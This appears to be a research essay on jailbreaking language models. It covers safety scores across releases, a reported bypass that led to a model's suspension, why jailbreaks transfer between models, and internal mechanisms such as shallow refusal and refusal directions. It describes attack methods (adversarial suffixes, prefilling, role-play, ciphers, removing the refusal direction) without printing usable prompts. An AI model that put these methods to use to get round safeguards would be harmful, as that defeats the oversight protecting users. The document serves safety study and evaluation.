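Astra's worst results relative to GPT-5.6 Sol are small declines on tests without deliberate jailbreaks. On biology prompts, its score for handling severe requests safely rose from 0.943 to 0.998, but its score for answering benign ones fell from 0.989 to 0.978. Its safety score on cybersecurity chats drawn from real use fell from 0.983 to 0.970. GPT-6 Sol and Luna scored lower still, at 0.957 and 0.951. In the same release, Astra's resistance to stored cyber jailbreaks rose by more than 30 points, so a model can improve at resisting elaborate attacks while getting slightly worse at handling more ordinary risky conversations.

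Scores can also change between updates that keep the same product name. On a set of difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing, OpenAI reports scores of 0.913 for GPT-5.5 Instant, 0.959 for its May update and 0.967 for its June update. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.959, slightly below the older model's June update.

Anthropic's cards compare models in the same way. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 97.27% of plainly harmful requests and Opus 4.1 to 98.76%, so the failure rate fell by more than half. The test used only single-message requests in English. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on similar tests.

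Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in overall resistance to misuse, but Anthropic also found minor regressions on two kinds of attack, which an overall score would not show. One is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The other is a system prompt written to make the model misbehave.

Test sets also change, which limits how far back anyone can trace a trend. OpenAI has retired some older tests because recent models score close to the maximum. It warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different system cards directly, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The safest comparisons are between models in the same table, because the developer has usually run them on the same test.

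Comparisons between companies are harder still. VentureBeat compared the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and found that the two developers measured resistance to attack differently. Anthropic reported results over many attempts, with attacks on Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeding 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figure for 100 attempts would have been about 99%. The lower figure suggests that some targets were much harder to break than others.

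### How long does it take to break a model?

Another way to compare releases is by how long skilled testers take to break each one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies compares two unnamed models released six months apart. The team looked for universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many harmful requests and could help someone through a long process. Finding one took about 10 minutes for the earlier model and over seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long. The team has still jailbroken every model it has tested.

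Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", and the two times aren't quite comparable. The team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes are closer to the time needed to repeat a known attack than to find a new one. If the later model's developer had blocked that attack, the time could have risen sharply even if new attacks were no harder to find. But Davies also says that his team's methods keep improving. With the older methods, testers might have needed even longer to break the later model, so the increase could also be an underestimate.

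Davies argues that most of the improvement comes from targeted investment by developers, and that more capable models are not automatically much safer. In a competition his team ran with the security company Gray Swan, models that scored higher on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, were only slightly harder to attack.

Another of his comparisons supports this argument more strongly because it involves only one model. The team took about five hours to jailbreak it for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The model's general capability and lineage are the same in both cases, so neither can explain the gap on its own. Davies attributes the gap to dedicated work on biology, such as separate classifiers and extra training. Part of it could also come from the tasks, since a detailed and accurate answer about biology may be harder to obtain than other harmful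 text.

Testers therefore need to compare releases within the same category of harm. A developer could greatly strengthen its biology safeguards while an old role-play jailbreak still works in almost every other category. Davies also found large differences between companies: some of their latest models took about 30 minutes to break, and others about five hours. In the talk, he mentions his team's work on GPT-5 but none of the models released in 2026.

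### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Like the later 5.1 versions, the two products share one model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. On 12 June, in response to a reported jailbreak, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either product. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

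According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

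Anthropic argues that this jailbreak was narrow and that no one had found a universal one for Fable. The Schneier on Security blog post *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) says only that the restriction "was bypassed within days", without distinguishing between the two. Both accounts can be true, since a safeguard can fail against one technique and still stop most others.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it lists, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic says that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass, so these results don't show that the jailbreak recurred across the eight models. The tests do suggest that the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get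 elsewhere, though Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion.

To fix the flaw, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic mentions no change to the model. If the classifier was the only change, this is a rare public case in which we can tell what stopped a jailbreak, and the model would presumably still give the same answer as before if the request reached it. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it is based on.

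The new classifier blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The system sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. The fix therefore stops Fable from helping users find these vulnerabilities, but the older model may still help them.

A change of policy between releases can complicate a replay test. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that all users may use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. If a tester replayed the Amazon researchers' prompts on Opus 5, the model might well find the same flaws, but Anthropic no longer forbids this. A judge still using Fable 5's policy would wrongly report that the jailbreak had persisted.

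Anthropic has also tried to avoid blocking requests unnecessarily. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports the company's claim that Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has safeguards as robust as Fable 5.1's. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests.

After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Under the draft, a jailbreak's rating depends on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A rating would add useful information to a replay test, because the same jailbreak could become more serious on a new release if the model is more capable, or less serious if other tools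 have caught up.

### What developers keep private

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details of their tests. OpenAI releases only a summary of its internal Safeguards Report because the full version contains details that could help attackers. It also withholds the biological attack scenarios it uses to plan its safeguards, but shares them with selected outside experts. Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing.

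These reasons clearly apply to the text of attacks that might still work, but less clearly to other information that would help outsiders understand a change between releases. Without publishing any stored attacks, a developer could report how many stopped working and how many started working. It could also name the model whose weights each version started from, as Google does for several Gemini models. Results for a version trained without a particular safety method would be especially useful, because they could show whether that method caused the improvement.

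Developers should have much of the material they need for such tests. OpenAI asks its outside red-teamers to submit the full record of each attack so it can reproduce and fix the problem. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, and has set up a programme for researchers to report new ones.

Outside evaluators may be able to check more of this work without making it public. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on site. The protocols include rules on publication and disclosure periods.

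## Why do models with no common ancestor fall to the same jailbreak?

When a jailbreak works on two versions of a model, they may not have inherited the weakness from a common ancestor. A tester therefore also needs to know how often the same jailbreak works on unrelated models, and what makes that more likely.

### Attack strings that crossed between developers

In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced GCG, an attack that adds a string of apparently meaningless text to a harmful request. A program keeps adjusting the string until the model starts to comply. This requires access to the model's weights, so the researchers developed their strings on open models, then tried them on closed ones. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that strings developed on an open model called Vicuna raised a measure of harmful helpfulness by around 24% on GPT-3.5,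 GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2.

Vicuna did have one connection to these targets, because its developers made it by fine-tuning a Llama model on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues suggested that this might explain why their strings worked best on OpenAI's models.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) later described this kind of transfer as inconsistent and hard to predict, especially when the target has had heavy safety training. Angell (2026) said in a talk that GCG strings no longer work well on most models. Transfer also depends on more than the two models. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) identify three statistical properties that correlate strongly with transfer, one of which concerns the harmful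 request before a string is added.

### Measuring strength, success and similarity

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (ICLR 2026), Angell and colleagues set out to predict when a jailbreak will transfer from one model to another. They tested 20 open chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. They then sampled ten responses to each input from every model, or about two million responses in total.

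A judge built on GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). The researchers calculated two figures from the ten scores:

strength = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J₁₀) / 10

success = the highest of J₁, J₂, …, J₁₀

If a model refuses nine times and then gives a detailed answer that scores 0.9, the jailbreak has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. Large differences like this were common. For nearly one in five prompts, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1.

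The researchers also needed a measure of how similar two models are. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers called a representation. Angell and colleagues recorded each model's representations of 10,000 harmless prompts, about 80% of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. They then compared these neighbour lists between models:

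overlap = links that appear in both models' lists / links that appear in at least one

A small example has four prompts, with one neighbour each:

| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model A | Nearest prompt in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bake bread | Boil rice | Boil rice |
| Boil rice | Bake bread | Bake bread |
| Fix a bicycle | Mend a tap | Mend a tap |
| Mend a tap | Fix a bicycle | Boil rice |

Together, the models have five different links and share three of them, so their overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. In the real test, two models with unrelated neighbour lists would have an overlap of only about 0.005.

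The comparison uses only the distances between prompts within each model, so it works even when the two models' representations differ in length. The researchers chose harmless prompts so that refusal behaviour would not affect the result.

### What similarity predicts

The 20 models form 190 pairs, or 380 if each direction of transfer counts separately. For each pair, Angell and colleagues measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a jailbreak that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than a jailbreak that failed on the second. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They averaged the scores for the two directions.

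No pair of highly similar models had a low score. Scores varied widely among pairs with low similarity, and some were high. High similarity is therefore a good sign that strong jailbreaks will transfer, but low similarity doesn't rule out transfer.

In his talk, Angell called the overall correlation loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large. They form 15 pairs, and four of those are within one family.

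The AUROC score also doesn't measure what share of jailbreaks transfer. If 99% of the jailbreaks failed on a model, its score could still be close to 1, as long as the few that worked were the strongest on the other model. Some strategies may work better than others on almost any model, which could explain why some pairs of dissimilar models scored well.

Angell pointed out that models from the same family tend to be more similar, perhaps because their developers used the same data or trained one on another's outputs. The correlation alone therefore can't show whether similarity itself matters or only accompanies a shared history. A listener at the talk objected that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts in nearly the same way before and after refusal training, but would refuse harmful requests only afterwards.

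According to the 2026 version, jailbreaks that give the model a persona also transfer far more often than those that disguise the request with a cipher. Angell's talk suggests one reason. When an attack removes all the vowels from a request, for example, the model may not understand it and may give a harmless answer. In the hypothetical case, the role-play's success on all three versions of the assistant would therefore be only weak evidence that they share weights.

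### Training one model on another's harmless answers

To test whether similarity causes transfer rather than only correlating with it, Angell and colleagues made models more similar and checked whether transfer increased. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's answers. In each of the main experiment's three pairs, the teacher and student came from different model families. Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen 2.5 14B.

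Each teacher answered about 52,000 harmless instructions, and the student trained on the answers. The researchers never sent any teacher a harmful request. Because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, they also trained the student on 5,120 of its own earlier refusals.

The overlap between Gemma 2 27B and its student rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the share of neighbours they had in common rose from about 44% to 59%. For the other two pairs, the overlap rose by 0.10 to 0.12. In a separate control experiment, distillation between two Llama models hardly changed their similarity, possibly because they already shared much of their training.

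The researchers then selected the jailbreaks that were strong on each student and measured their average success on its teacher. The average rose for all three pairs at every minimum strength they tried from 0.5 to 0.9. They also developed new GCG strings on each student before and after distillation, and those developed after always worked better on the teacher.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers compared each student with an earlier version of itself. Two models that happen to be similar may also share data, size or safety methods. Here, each student started from the same weights in both comparisons and its teacher never changed, so those factors can't explain the increase.

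But the results on the stored jailbreaks have at least two possible explanations. The teacher stayed the same, so each stored jailbreak worked as well on it as before. Only the set of jailbreaks that counted as strong on the student changed. The student may have picked up the teacher's particular weaknesses. Or the extra refusal examples may have made the student harder to break, so that only the best jailbreaks still counted as strong, and those would do better on almost any model. A tester could distinguish these explanations by training the same student on the same refusals but a third model's harmless answers. If transfer to the original teacher rose just as much, the teacher's answers would not be the reason.

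It's also less certain that similarity itself caused the increase. Training on another model's answers can change a student model's tone and readiness to help, as well as its representations. Angell and colleagues found that transfer didn't closely follow similarity during training. They think this is because they measured similarity at only one layer. The 2025 version says the added similarity "causally" improves transfer, whereas the 2026 abstract says increasing similarity "systematically" increases it. The main experiment covered only three pairs of models with one training setup.

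### Attacks on the input and attacks inside the model

Gupta and colleagues explain how two models can share jailbreaks even when their internal numbers look completely different. They distinguish attacks that change a model's input, such as its prompt, from attacks that change its representations directly.

Two tiny models could each turn a prompt into the same two numbers but store them in opposite orders. Model A outputs its first number and model B outputs its second, so their outputs match on every prompt, and any prompt that misleads A also misleads B. For example, if A stores 2 and 5, B stores 5 and 2, and both output 2. But if an attacker adds 3 to the first stored number in each model, A's output rises to 5 while B's stays at 2.

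The researchers prove a more general version. Suppose a model's output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input *x* and *w* gives the weight of each number in the output. A second model can compute exactly the same output from a rotated representation. If an attacker adds a change δ to both representations, the outputs change by

w · δ in the first model and w · (Qδ) in the second,

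where *Q* is the rotation. If the rotation is random and the representation has *H* numbers, the best attack on the first model has an effect on the second that averages about √(2 / (πH)) of its original size. Llama 3 8B has representations of 4,096 numbers, so the effect would be about 1.2%, and it would be as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

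They tested the idea with soft prompts, which are adjustable lists of numbers that go into the model before the user's text and don't correspond to any words. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost always failed on independently developed models, but they transferred consistently between versions fine-tuned from the same Llama model.

The fine-tuned versions' representations pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average for independently developed models was below 0.05. The 2025 paper treats this alignment as one sufficient condition for transfer, but the later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, calls it "the deciding mechanism".

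These results are compatible with Angell and colleagues' finding that unrelated models have similar representations, because the two groups measured different things. A rotation changes the direction of every representation but keeps the distances between them the same, so two models could have identical neighbour lists and a cosine similarity near zero. They would be similar by Angell and colleagues' measure, but a soft prompt developed on one could still fail on the other.

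Even text attacks don't always transfer. Gupta and colleagues developed GCG strings on pairs of models that accept both images and text, then tried them on 14 others. A single string's success rate could range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model. There was some evidence that the strings worked better on models built around the same language model.

### Text attacks fitted to one model

In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) observed that successful jailbreaks tend to move a model's representation of a harmful request closer to its representations of harmless ones. They tried to improve two text attacks, GCG and AutoDAN (which evolves readable prompts), by making this movement the attacks' goal. They ran each attack on Llama 2 7B Chat for 520 harmful requests, then tried the first 100 resulting prompts on six other models. The table shows how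 many of those 100 succeeded on each model.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B (developed here) | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Gemma 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 40 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 30 | 0 |
| GCG, guided | 75 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 4 | 24 | 1 |
| AutoDAN | 11 | 1 | 0 | 35 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| AutoDAN, guided | 13 | 4 | 0 | 34 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The guidance nearly doubled GCG's success on Llama 2 7B, but most of the prompts still failed on the six other models. Guided GCG did slightly better than ordinary GCG on five of those six, though it also started with many more working attacks. On Vicuna, for example, successes rose from 8 to 15, about the same proportional increase as on Llama 2 7B.

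Lin and colleagues concluded that the guidance did not help attacks transfer. They suggest that differences in architecture, data and training lead models to represent harmfulness differently. Angell and colleagues' results are still compatible with this, because Lin and colleagues fitted each attack to one model, while most of the 33 strategies in the larger study were ready-made prompts.

The table also shows why a transfer rate is weak evidence of lineage. The Vicuna model in this test comes from the same Llama 2 base model as Llama 2 7B Chat, yet ordinary GCG prompts worked more often on GPT-3.5, which comes from a different developer, than on Vicuna. AutoDAN prompts did often work on Vicuna, but Vicuna is easy to break. AutoDAN attacks run directly on it succeeded 99% of the time.

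### Using unrelated models as controls

Suppose 100 jailbreaks work on version A, and 60 of them also work on version B. If about 55 of the 100 also work on a typical unrelated model, a shared history would explain little of the overlap between A and B. If only 15 do, a shared history becomes much more plausible.

The tester should use several controls that are about as easy to break as version B. If the controls were much harder to break, B would look closely related to A only because it was weak. If they were much easier to break, they could hide a real relationship. The tester can check how easy each model is to break with attacks developed separately on that model.

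The controls should also be similar in capability to the models being compared. A small control might resist a cipher attack only because it can't decode the cipher, which would make a failure shared by two larger models look like evidence of common ancestry. The tester should report role-play and cipher attacks separately, since the high transfer rate of role-play attacks could hide a more distinctive pattern in the cipher results.

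Even a good set of controls can't show that two models share weights. Version B's developer might have trained it on A's answers, as Vicuna's developers did with ChatGPT's. The distillation experiment suggests this could give two models more jailbreaks in common even if all the answers were harmless. Removing harmful conversations from the training data would then not remove the cause, and a record of each model's starting weights would not reveal it. The tester needs to know whether any of B's training data came from another model. The tester also needs to know this about the controls, because a control trained on A's answers would no longer be unrelated to A.

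Angell and colleagues measured whether jailbreaks that work on the student also work on the teacher. A developer that wants to know whether its model has picked up another model's weaknesses could test this more directly. It could collect jailbreaks that work on the teacher but not on the student, train the student on the teacher's answers, and count how many then work on the student. For comparison, it would also need to train a copy of the original student on another model's answers.

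If the tester has the weights of both models, soft prompts could help show whether the models share copied weights or one was trained on the other's answers. There is no obvious reason why training on a teacher's answers would make a student store its representations in the same directions as the teacher, so a soft prompt that works on both would suggest shared weights. This test only works if the two models' representations have the same length.

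## What inside a model lets a jailbreak survive fine-tuning?

A fine-tuned variant starts with its source model's weights, so a jailbreak survives if the new training leaves in place whatever the jailbreak exploits. Researchers have proposed several overlapping accounts of what jailbreaks exploit, and more than one can be true of the same model.

### Conflicting goals and gaps in safety training

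Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can force a choice between these goals. In the hypothetical role-play case, refusing would mean disobeying the instruction to stay in character.

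They call the other reason mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to interpret a harmful request in a form it never learned to refuse, such as an encoded message.

The researchers built attacks on these two ideas and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, and 317 more that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused when asked directly. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the prompts, including all 32 from the red-teaming. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, without scoring its accuracy. Developers had used requests like those 32 to guide safety training, so the training had covered the subjects of the requests but not the way the attacks presented them.

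"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" also tested whether the attacks worked for the reasons it proposed. One attack told the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic agreement. Replacing the agreement with a plain greeting stopped GPT-4 from giving the harmful answers. Another attack banned the usual wording of a refusal. Reversing its rules, so that the prompt encouraged apologies, made it fail on every request in the set. The attacks therefore needed instructions that conflicted with refusing, not just extra text.

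If competing objectives are responsible, a jailbreak should survive any fine-tuning that rewards following instructions and adds nothing about refusal. Mismatched generalisation predicts that fine-tuning can also create new vulnerabilities, for example by teaching a model another language without any refusals in that language. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't solve either problem. A larger model has the same competing objectives, and it may understand more forms of request that safety training missed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the related prediction that combining attacks can succeed even when a model resists each one separately.

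The main objection is that these explanations are too flexible, because almost any successful jailbreak can be described as a conflict of goals or a gap in training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and says the specific reasons for failure are still poorly understood. The explanations also don't predict how often a jailbreak will work. GPT-6 Astra still has to be both helpful and safe, yet it resisted over 90% of OpenAI's stored jailbreaks. OpenAI credits targeted training for that result, so it doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues, who argued only that scale would not be enough by itself.

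### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues studied base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma and found that safety training often mostly affects the first few tokens of the answer. If the model begins with an apology, it goes on to refuse, but if something gets it past the opening without refusing, it may continue much as it would have without safety training.

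Suppose a harmful answer consists of a compliant opening and 50 more tokens. At each of those tokens, the model has a 99% chance of carrying on rather than breaking off to refuse. The chance of a complete answer is then

chance of a compliant opening × 0.99⁵⁰.

The table compares a model without refusal training, a model whose training changed only the opening of its response, and a model whose training also lowered the chance that it carries on at each token to 95%.

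| Version | Chance of a compliant opening | Chance of carrying on for 50 tokens | Direct request succeeds | Attack that supplies the opening succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 90% | 60.5% | 54.5% | 60.5% |
| Training changed the opening only | 1% | 60.5% | 0.6% | 60.5% |
| Training also changed later tokens | 1% | 7.7% | 0.08% | 7.7% |

An attack that supplies the opening works as well on the second model as on the one with no refusal training. A tester who sent only direct requests would miss this and conclude that both trained models were safe.

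Suppose a company fine-tunes the second model on harmless customer-service chats that nearly always begin with a cheerful agreement. If the chance of a compliant opening to a harmful request rises from 1% to 30%, direct requests will succeed about 18% of the time. The attack that supplies the compliant opening still succeeds 60.5% of the time, because fine-tuning has not changed what the model does after that opening.

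If this account is right, jailbreaks that get a model past the opening of its answer should work on both the source model and its variants, unless fine-tuning changes how the model handles later tokens. This can be tested directly by prefilling the start of the answer, an attack on which Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than its predecessor.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token in 200 unsafe responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 after a standard form of preference training and 9.0 after training in stages. The models trained in stages also resisted prefilling better. Shallow refusal therefore results from particular training methods, not from safety training in general. Even the standard method had some effect well past the opening, since its average was above zero.

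A stronger objection is that only the refusal may be shallow, while the information needed for it lasts throughout the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a response. The model's representations at these markers separated harmful from harmless responses more clearly as the response went on, while the ordinary tokens of the response gave a much weaker signal. A fine-tuned variant could therefore lose its refusals and still carry a clear internal signal that its answer is harmful.

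Reasoning models also make it harder to say what counts as the opening, because they write out their reasoning before they answer. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, supplied gpt-oss-20b with the start of its reasoning. When that text excused the request, the model switched from refusing to complying on six of ten harmful requests, and on five of the same ten when the test was repeated. When the text treated the request as suspicious, the model switched from complying to refusing on all seven harmless requests tested. The samples are small, but in this model the prompt alone did not determine whether it would refuse.

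### A direction for refusal

Arditi and colleagues (2024) concluded that a single direction in a model's representations controls whether it refuses. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, sets out the calculation. At one layer and one token position, researchers average the representations of many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

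If each representation had only two numbers, harmful prompts might average (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). The refusal direction *r* would then be (4, 0), so only the first number would distinguish the two groups.

Researchers can test whether the direction matters by changing the model's representations while it runs. The model largely stops refusing if they remove the part of every representation that lies along *r*, which in this example means setting the first number to zero. Adding more of *r* makes it refuse more. Both changes require access to the model's internals, so ordinary users of a closed product cannot make them.

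Chang and colleagues removed the direction from twelve small models with the same safety training. The share of plain harmful requests that the models did not refuse rose from 22–30% to 80–98%. Removing a random direction from three of the models changed the share by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

### How text jailbreaks use the same direction

A jailbreak written in ordinary text can change where a request falls along a direction, though it can't delete the direction. Lin and colleagues measured this shift along the line between the centres of the harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama 2 7B Chat, unmodified harmful requests averaged 85.0 units from the harmless centre, failed GCG attacks 72.6, and successful ones 45.5.

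The pattern was less consistent in Gemma 7B. With PAIR, successful prompts were slightly further from the harmless centre than failed ones (35.9 units compared with 33.9). Lin and colleagues attributed this to Gemma's lack of explicit safety alignment. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, chose the Gemma family partly because they considered its safety training close to that of leading commercial models.

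Chang and colleagues found a similar relationship in all twelve of their models. The further a jailbreak prompt lay along the refusal direction, the less often it worked, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.78. Then, in one model, they moved every jailbreak prompt along this direction. The non-refusal rate was 48% with no change, 21% when they moved the prompts two standard deviations towards refusal, and 74% when they moved them the same distance away from it.

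They also tested whether the direction helps determine which jailbreaks work. For each prompt, they changed one model's position along its refusal direction to match the position in a model from another pretraining run. Changing this one number per prompt made the two models' vulnerability profiles much more alike, closing about 49% of the gap between the correlation for separate runs and the correlation for two models built on the same run. When they assigned the numbers to the wrong prompts, the profiles became less alike.

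The result depends heavily on where in the model the researchers make the edit. The same edit at another layer and token position closed only about 3% of the gap. The researchers also tested only one-billion-parameter models and one data recipe, meaning one pretraining corpus with its filtering and mixing choices.

If fine-tuning leaves the refusal direction in place, a jailbreak that works by moving requests along it should keep working. Labunets followed the direction through the released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2. The direction was effective after supervised fine-tuning, and it pointed nearly the same way after the later stages, preference training and reinforcement learning. Removing it had a larger effect after those later stages than after supervised fine-tuning. Each stage used different data and methods, so we can't tell from this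 comparison which change was responsible.

### Why refusal may be so concentrated

Labunets also offers a reason why one direction can control so much, which links this account to shallow safety training. Refusals in training data often begin with the same few words, so each example pushes the model towards the same first token, and the resulting changes inside the model point in similar directions.

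He measures the variety of these openings with

variety = 1 / share of refusals that begin with the most common token.

The variety is 1 if every refusal begins with "I", and 16 if refusals are spread evenly over 16 first tokens. To test the idea, he fine-tuned copies of the OLMo model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts, with refusals that began in 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different ways. He compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the prompts. In copies with more varied openings, the internal changes were spread over more directions, and removing one direction had less effect on refusals.

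The experiment used one small model and only 40 prompts. Labunets also tested removing just one direction, so an attacker who removed several might still succeed.

### Several directions, or two separate signals?

In 2025, researchers revised the idea of a single refusal direction. According to Chang and colleagues' summary, Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal occupies a region with a few dimensions, and Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. If these findings hold, fine-tuning could weaken some dimensions of refusal and leave others working, and a jailbreak could stop a model from refusing while the model still represents the request as harmful.

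Reblitz-Richardson found support for the separation in gpt-oss-20b, where the harmfulness direction and a later refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.16. But the result depends on how researchers construct the directions. When he built both at the same position from overlapping sets of prompts, their similarity was 0.977, which he considers close to tautological.

He also tested what refusal depends on in OLMo 3 7B. He took 42 pairs of closely matched requests that led the model to opposite moral judgements, and swapped parts of the model's internal activity between the requests in each pair. Swapping only the part that represents moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the full effect on refusal. A single harmfulness direction affected refusal about as much as the whole moral part did, so refusal in this model seems to depend on a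 fairly simple signal of harm. However, with 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the contrast with moral judgement includes zero.

In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral part accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgement. A jailbreak that hides obvious signs of harm might therefore keep working on descendants of OLMo 3 but work less well on descendants of Llama 3.1.

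Chang and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction this way in models from 75 pretraining runs, but it may mostly have tracked how the instructions ended. In 71 of the runs, the last token of the instruction explained 97% to 99% of the variation along that direction. In the prompts used to find it, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The researchers stopped using it as a comparison. The last token was less of a problem for their refusal direction, whose link with vulnerability barely changed when they accounted for that token.

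### Does the refusal structure exist before post-training?

If the structure comes from pretraining, every model built on the same base could share it, even if different companies did the post-training. If it comes from post-training, a developer could in principle produce a different structure by redoing post-training from the base model.

Labunets' results suggest that post-training creates it. OLMo 2 1B hardly refused anything before supervised fine-tuning, and removing the direction he calculated from the base model made almost no difference.

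Reblitz-Richardson reached a similar conclusion with OLMo 3 7B. He calculated a direction in the base model from the same kinds of prompts and compared it with the refusal direction after post-training. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, which is low but above chance, since 95% of comparable random directions scored below 0.070. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the base-model direction settled into its final form, yet its similarity to the later refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. By contrast, the model's representation of moral content was almost complete by the end of pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning rotated it by about 40 degrees without rebuilding it.

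Chang and colleagues found that the base model still strongly affects the refusal direction. When they gave one base model the same post-training twice, with the examples in a different order, the resulting models' refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.947. When they gave that post-training to base models from separate pretraining runs, the average was −0.021, so the directions were essentially unrelated. Both comparisons used the same post-training data, so the difference must come from the base models.

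The separate runs may still store the same refusal mechanism in different coordinates, as in Gupta and colleagues' example of two models that hold the same numbers in a different order. To check, Chang and colleagues calculated a rotation that aligned one model's representations with another's, then used it to carry a refusal direction across. Removing the rotated direction had on average 90% of the effect of removing the model's own direction, while removing the other model's direction without rotating it had almost no effect. A rotation calculated from mismatched prompts gave only about 4% of the effect. For 11 of the 12 models, the method met the standard they had set in advance.

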